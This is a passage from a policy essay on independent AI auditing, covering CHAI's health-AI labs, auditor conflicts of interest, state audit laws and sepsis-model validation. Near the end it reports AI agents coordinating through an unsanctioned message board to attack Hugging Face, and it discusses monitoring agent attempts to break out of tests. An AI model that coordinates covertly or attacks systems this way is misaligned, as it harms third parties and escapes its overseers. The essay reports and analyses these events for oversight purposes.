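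Testing could have become compulsory in practice if a powerful institution had adopted it. The federal government might have done so, because the health department's January 2025 plan raised the possibility of rules to encourage private validation of AI. CHAI also issued AI guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. If the Joint Commission ever made such guidance a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have to follow it and vendors would have to supply whatever it required. The worry was therefore a reasonable forecast, but as of October 2025 a hospital could ignore CHAI entirely without obvious consequences.

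### Officials on the board

Tripathi and Tazbaz sat on CHAI's board while the department was considering outside testing, but they had no vote and stayed for about four months, and Pencina said they had the appropriate federal approvals. Better evidence of close ties is that both men had co-written the 2023 proposal for the labs, and that Califf said at CHAI's launch that the FDA would look to CHAI for an approach to regulating generative AI. Shuren said two months later that neither the FDA nor CHAI worked for the other. This was legally correct, but it understated how much the FDA hoped to get from CHAI.

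The rest of the accusation is weaker. O'Neill and Makary wrote that CHAI was "designated as a top candidate" to audit developers, but they cited no contract or document. Anderson also could not explain Palm's September 2024 announcement of a national network, which would be odd if the department had already chosen CHAI to run it. And CHAI never had the power to regulate. Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* reports that O'Neill himself told Politico this and said he wanted to correct the "perception" that CHAI was a regulator.

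Anderson replied with a letter telling members that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role". This is accurate but does not fully answer the concern about accountability. A company that thinks the FDA has treated it unfairly can appeal, go to court or complain to Congress, which controls the agency's budget. It would have had far fewer options if a bad report from a private lab had driven away its customers. O'Neill and Makary were right that a government should not rely on assessors it cannot hold to account.

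But they proposed no other assessor for hospitals to use. They welcomed "a robust consortium of voices" suggesting best practices, and O'Neill said he supported transparency that would help buyers decide. A year later ONC, an office in the same department, abolished the federal model-card provision.

### The departures of Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon and Microsoft were two of CHAI's four founding industry partners. By 10 October 2025, Amazon had not renewed its membership and Microsoft was reviewing its own, according to STAT's *HHS wants to weaken AI coalition pushing for more regulation* (2025). Neither company linked its decision to the administration. Microsoft later left as well, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, gave up his seat on CHAI's board.

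Fierce Healthcare attributes both departures to the op-ed. The timing makes some connection likely, and large companies have good reason to avoid a quarrel with the health department. But a membership due for renewal in early October may have been in doubt before the op-ed appeared, and neither company has confirmed a political motive. Anderson said no hospital or other care provider left and several joined, including Emory and University of Virginia Health. One executive who had worked closely with CHAI thought the damage would last, because companies now had to ask whether joining an industry consortium carried "more risk than reward".

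### Assessors who depend on the assessed

O'Neill and Makary opened their article by asking readers to imagine the government putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. Less than a year later, the same administration got frontier AI companies to promise to hire their own auditors. The risk under this accord is that auditors will depend on the companies that hire them. The gatekeeper problem is small, because the companies will not audit one another and nobody needs an auditor's approval to release a model.

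This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a developer asks three firms to bid for an audit. Two want several months and access to internal records, and the third offers to test one product in three weeks. If the developer hires the third firm, every sentence in the report may be true even though the auditor never looked at the main risk. The losing firms will probably ask for less time and access next time. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small and so risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

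Avani Desai has made the best-known criticism of the accord on this point. She is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules. Desai observes that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then be hired to judge them. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

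Her criticism is sound, whatever her interest in it, but her remedies are more open to question. All of them would leave the developer free to choose and pay its auditor, and they would suit firms that already hold accreditations. New auditors might then complain about Schellman much as Soni complained about CHAI's founders.

Some supporters of audits think reputation will keep auditors honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had approved the energy company Enron's false accounts. The collapse gave other auditors reason to fear the consequences of fraud, but Andersen also had a reputation to lose and still signed the accounts, and investors learned the truth too late to protect themselves.

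*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, sets a broader standard. The center thinks effective assessment has to address the most consequential ways a system creates risk and the harms that most affect people. It warns that without careful design, assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. Although the audits were compulsory, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

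Independence also can't make up for poor tests. In a companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the same researchers note that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An auditor with no ties to the developer would face these difficulties too. Still, the lack of agreed measures makes dependence more dangerous, because an assessor who wants to please a client has more room to choose a flattering test.

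BeeKeeperAI's testing service had the same weakness, since the developer was to pay for the test and could keep a bad result private. CHAI had been accused of planning a cartel, but what it built had almost no power over vendors. Addressing one of the two objections tends to worsen the other. Companies can ignore an assessor whose approval they don't need, or shop for an easier one, but requiring its approval for everybody gives the assessor some of a regulator's power, and somebody then has to supervise it.

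### State laws and the clearinghouse proposal

Three states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition. The coalition is not a neutral observer, since it offered input on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California bills. The laws call these auditors independent verification organisations, bodies that a state recognises to check AI developers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a federal scheme.

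| Measure | What it does | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, on keeping the results and on publishing them | Law; the governor has signed it |
| California SB 813 | Asks a state agency to convene working groups, which will establish standards and procedures for verification organisations | Law; the groups have yet to set the standards |
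| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit | Law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of verification organisations and recommend a bill | Law; legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027 |
| Federal clearinghouse | Would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign auditors to audits | Proposal |

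Illinois has gone furthest in restricting developers. They can't skip the audit, and the rules on access and publication should make it harder for them to withhold information from the auditor or hide its report. The audit supports a wider duty to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to update it every year. What the audits achieve will depend partly on how specific those plans are, because a vague plan is easy to comply with. Requiring an audit also doesn't by itself change who picks the auditor or who pays.

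California's two measures on auditors should partly answer Desai's question about who is qualified. They also bring back the gatekeeper problem in a stronger form than CHAI did, because unregistered auditors will not be allowed to work. But the state will keep the register, and voters can replace the legislators responsible for it. If the largest developers and audit firms dominate the working groups, California will have given established companies the influence over entry that CHAI's critics feared, and given that influence legal force.

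California already has some public checking of developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. Ziosi and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen its ability to carry out evaluations.

Only the clearinghouse would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published on 28 September, the day before the accord, proposes that developers pay fees to finance a pool of accredited auditors and that the clearinghouse decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor could then report bad results without risking the developer's next contract, because the developer would not award it. This is the most direct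 answer to the problem of dependence. Its main weakness is that paying the fee would be voluntary, so a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out unless Congress or its customers gave it a reason to take part.

### Pressure on public assessors

The clearinghouse would also have to be independent of the government. Its designers, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. They conclude that Congress should leave the testing to accredited private auditors and give agencies a role in overseeing them. But a federal clearinghouse that accredits and assigns auditors would itself be an attractive target for partisan influence.

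The recent history of the government's own AI testing centre suggests that this is a practical concern. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a division of the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited an October news report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also describes a director who was gone within days of his appointment in April, a successor who resigned after a few months, and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what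 the British equivalent receives.

Critics of the arrangement, including Siegel Singh, worry about political control of technical judgements, and some fear officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that access to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The two former officials spoke anonymously, the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, and nobody has identified a finding that officials altered. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Until it resumes publication, outsiders cannot tell whether political pressure has affected its findings.

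## What the evidence says about demand, local testing and money

Political pressure may also have helped end CHAI's laboratories. The other possible causes are weak demand for testing before purchase, the cost of monitoring tools already in use, and unsettled questions about payment and intellectual property. Almost all the evidence comes from one investigation by Fierce Healthcare, which relies heavily on what Anderson remembered a year later. The reporter accepted a job at a healthcare AI company while working on the story, though according to an editor's note, the company was not a source.

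### Why the labs ended

Anderson says CHAI misjudged what hospitals wanted. Its leaders had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about testing a product before buying it, but they were more interested in "the post-deployment monitoring". He recalled talking in early 2025 to a hospital he called one of the best resourced in the country. He said it was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more. He did not name the hospital, so readers cannot check the figure.

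Many hospitals can share the result of a single test done before purchase, but monitoring needs a steady supply of each hospital's own data for as long as it uses the tool. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed four machine-learning models through 1.83 million records over two and a half years. The models' performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year. A hospital that had bought one of them after a good lab report would still have needed to monitor it. But CHAI had originally proposed that its labs also monitor products after deployment, so hospitals' interest in monitoring did not by itself make the labs pointless.

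The best evidence of weak demand is that BeeKeeperAI's testing service had no models to test when it opened in May 2025, and this evidence doesn't depend on Anderson's memory. It shows reluctance among developers, whereas Anderson was talking about hospitals. But developers would have had a strong reason to pay for testing if hospitals had refused to buy untested products.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) gives researchers' possible reasons why some hospitals skip thorough evaluation. These hospitals may be deterred by the cost, lack the technical skill, have no financial incentive, underestimate the harm, or believe that nobody requires it. A hospital that lacks the skill might welcome an outside lab, but one that sees no financial reason to test, or thinks testing is optional, probably won't pay a lab.

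The disputes over intellectual property and payment seem less important. CHAI's members were still arguing about both in October 2024, which must have slowed progress. But by May 2025 BeeKeeperAI had a workable answer to each (a secure platform and a fee for developers), and it still had no customers. One service for one disease is weak evidence, but if these disputes had been the main obstacles, resolving them should have brought in some customers.

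The effect of politics is harder to assess. Opposition in Congress began in spring 2024, and the two federal officials left CHAI's board that July. The change of administration in January 2025 then removed the people who had been considering rules to encourage private validation. Such rules might have created the demand that hospitals and developers were not creating themselves. The October 2025 op-ed came too late to have ended the labs, because Anderson dates their collapse to the beginning of that year and CHAI had announced the replacement scheme by June.

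Anderson says that CHAI's early meetings with the new administration went well, but he has a reason to prefer saying that CHAI listened to its members over saying that it lost its political sponsors. An executive who knew CHAI's work told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI rushed into defining deliverables before its community had agreed on what most needed doing. Weak demand is the best-supported cause. The loss of federal backing probably made it worse, but no document or witness has shown that it was decisive.

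### What a central test can tell a hospital

Suppose a lab tests the heart-failure model and correctly reports that its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%. Two hospitals buy the model, and each runs it on 1,000 patients. At the first, 10% of the patients will soon need a bed, and at the second only 2% will.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will need a bed | 100 | 20 |
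| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients who will not need a bed | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the condition:

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Nurses at the first hospital get roughly one false alert for each correct one, while those at the second get about six. Nurses at the second hospital may soon start ignoring the model, even though the lab's report was right.

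Anderson raised a related problem in November 2026 when he asked whether 95% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%. He answered, "We don't know the answer to these questions" (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Overall accuracy is also a poor basis for a pass mark when a condition is rare. At the second hospital, for example, a program that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate.

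The evidence on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests that sensitivity and specificity, like how common a condition is, vary between hospitals. The second hospital therefore may not be able to rely on the lab's figures to do this sum itself.

Epic, the market leader in health-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

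Part of that gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan team thought too imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A central lab would also have had to choose a definition. Results also varied among outside testers. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the same model, so it did worse than chance in at least one test.

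Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). To compare the sites fairly, they set the alert threshold at each one to the score, out of 100, that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
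|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Alerts were less reliable at Michigan than at MetroHealth because the model wrongly flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4% of MetroHealth's. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan, so the formula above would predict the opposite if the model worked equally well at both. Wong and colleagues think the model works less well for the more complex patients at large referral hospitals, and for sepsis that begins after admission. The cut-offs differed just as much, and Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's.

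A central lab could not have tested the exact model that any of these hospitals used, because each site had tuned its copy on its own past patients. It also could not have known how quickly each hospital runs blood tests. That matters because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. That advice applied to 30% of the encounters with sepsis at Michigan, compared with 10% at Emory.

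Still, the new version beat the old one on every measure at all four sites. A central lab could have found this, and the result would have been useful because more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, according to Epic. A shared test can expose a poor product or help a hospital choose between two, but the hospital can't use it to set the alert threshold or predict how many false alerts to expect. Neither a lab test nor this study shows whether an alert saves lives, which requires comparing what happens to patients with and without it.

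Sepsis may be an unusually hard case, and many other clinical tools may perform better at new sites, but nobody has checked most of them. The review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found validation outside the original setting, or at several centres, in only 15 (5.5%) of the records it charted in detail.

### How many hospitals test for themselves

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those users, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, or about 40% and 29% of all hospitals. Of the 2,425 hospitals that answered the question, 1,696 used predictive models, according to ONC's analysis of the same 2023 survey. Bielick and colleagues mistakenly treat all 2,425 as users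 when they quote the 61% and 44%.

The share of hospitals counted as testing their models also depends on how the question is worded. ONC reports that 80% of hospitals using models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy in 2023, but 63% had tested most or all of them. The 61% therefore probably counts hospitals that test most of the models they use. By 2024 the share testing most or all of their models had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, and 58% monitored most or all of their models after installing them. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the head of IT, and the survey did not measure the quality of the tests.

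These figures help explain the weak demand for labs. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system, had high operating margins or built their own models were more likely to test locally. The hospitals that could pay for a lab may already have a team to do the work, while poor hospitals need a lab but can't pay for it. Independent hospitals also buy less AI: 37% used predictive models in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. Even large organisations have gaps in testing. *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had dedicated data environments for testing it.

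### How CHAI and METR were funded

CHAI took money from organisations with a stake in its decisions. Its founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, though Fierce Healthcare does not make clear whether that was the total or the amount from each. Some of these systems build clinical AI themselves. The revenue-sharing deals with startups are potentially more troubling than a flat membership fee, because CHAI would earn more when those companies sold more. If CHAI also vetted any of them, it would have a financial interest in approving them. The terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether CHAI vetted companies whose revenue it shared.

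METR, the nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has stricter rules. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts free use of the companies' models. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's head, has cited this as one reason the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

The arrangement got a serious test in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents behaved. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits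 from OpenAI. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the investigators used the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

METR received the credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation, and was right to disclose them. The credits do not prove bias. That would require a finding that METR omitted or softened to please OpenAI, and nobody has identified one. METR also could not spend the credits on salaries, so it depended on OpenAI less than a firm that relies on audit fees would. By the same standard, CHAI's revenue-sharing deals are a reason to ask for the terms, but they do not show that it approved a bad company.

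OpenAI's control over the investigation is a bigger concern than the credits, because it would also have limited an assessor with its own money. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

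Money would still matter if such investigations became routine. The credits alone cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expected for a whole audit at their lowest level. A donor or government that wanted METR to refuse free credits would have to pay for replacements, and Barnes has said that fundraising already limits METR's hiring to some degree.

### What followed the labs

Several organisations have taken up parts of CHAI's original plan. CHAI itself now works with the Joint Commission on guidance for hospitals. This guidance could reach far more hospitals than the labs would have, but it covers how to manage AI tools, and somebody else still has to test them. By early 2026 CHAI had released a framework for its planned playbooks but not the playbooks.

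In the second half of 2025, URAC, which accredits healthcare organisations, and the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, both announced AI certification programmes. Fierce Healthcare describes them as ways for hospitals and developers to align their AI practices with technical and ethical standards. A certificate may be good evidence that a company is careful, but Michigan could not have learned from one to set its sepsis alert at 14.

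The project most similar to CHAI's labs is the AI Assessment Lab that the American Heart Association is developing with the data company Dandelion Health to validate predictive models for cardiovascular and related diseases. Because its scope is narrow, the lab does not need expertise in every kind of product, but it may struggle to find enough customers, a problem CHAI's members warned about in 2024.

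Government bodies could host assessors instead. In March 2026 MITRE and the US medical research agency, the NIH (2026), recommended a shared assurance lab that would produce benchmarks, testing methods and playbooks. The lab would serve researchers, so it would not directly help a hospital decide what to buy.

In *Misaligned by design*, Stummer, Tsai and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious scheme for generative AI in Nordic primary care. They keep the work that Shah and colleagues originally proposed but change who does it and who pays. National medicines agencies, primary-care research networks and the bodies that already check medical devices under EU law would host regional assessors. Developers would pay into a common pool and be assigned an assessor. Public money would cover monitoring after deployment, which Stummer and colleagues think no vendor has an incentive to fund. Assessors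 would publish every result, including failures, and test again after each substantial change to a model.

This proposal would fix two weaknesses of BeeKeeperAI's service, direct payment and private results. It resembles the clearinghouse proposed for frontier AI in the United States, but its fees for entering the market would be harder to avoid than voluntary fees. It is still a proposal, and it relies on public agencies and national patient registers that would be hard to copy in the United States.

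### From hospitals to frontier developers

CHAI's trouble finding customers came partly from the structure of its market. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Hospitals with at least one use reported an average of nine of the 16 listed uses, from suggesting billing codes to reading scans. They got their tools from health-record companies, other vendors and their own staff. An assessor in this market has to deal with many products and buyers, each bringing in a small fee.

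Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an auditor can spend months studying each one, and the fee is trivial next to the cost of training a model. But an auditor with so few clients depends more on each of them. If it loses one of six developers, it loses a large part of its market, whereas a testing lab with 200 vendors would hardly notice losing one.

Hospitals also have their own reasons to want a tool that works, since they treat the patients it affects and may be liable for mistakes. But frontier AI can harm people who never bought it. OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no customer's test before purchase could have prevented the attack. Demand from buyers was too weak to support CHAI's labs even though those buyers were exposed to the risk, so it would be unwise to expect buyers to pay for audits that mainly protect strangers. A legal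 duty like the one in Illinois is a more promising source of demand.

Local validation has no exact equivalent in frontier AI. A hospital can compare a model's alerts with what happened to its own patients, often without the vendor's help, but an outside investigator of a frontier developer needs the company's cooperation for nearly everything. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a thorough inquiry requires running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents.

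The arithmetic of rare events does apply to monitoring AI agents. If one in 10,000 of a developer's agent runs contains an attempt to break out of a test, a monitor for such attempts with the heart-failure model's 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in only about one alert in 1,250. An auditor who reported only the sensitivity and specificity would tell readers very little about whether the company's staff could find the real attempts among the false alarms.
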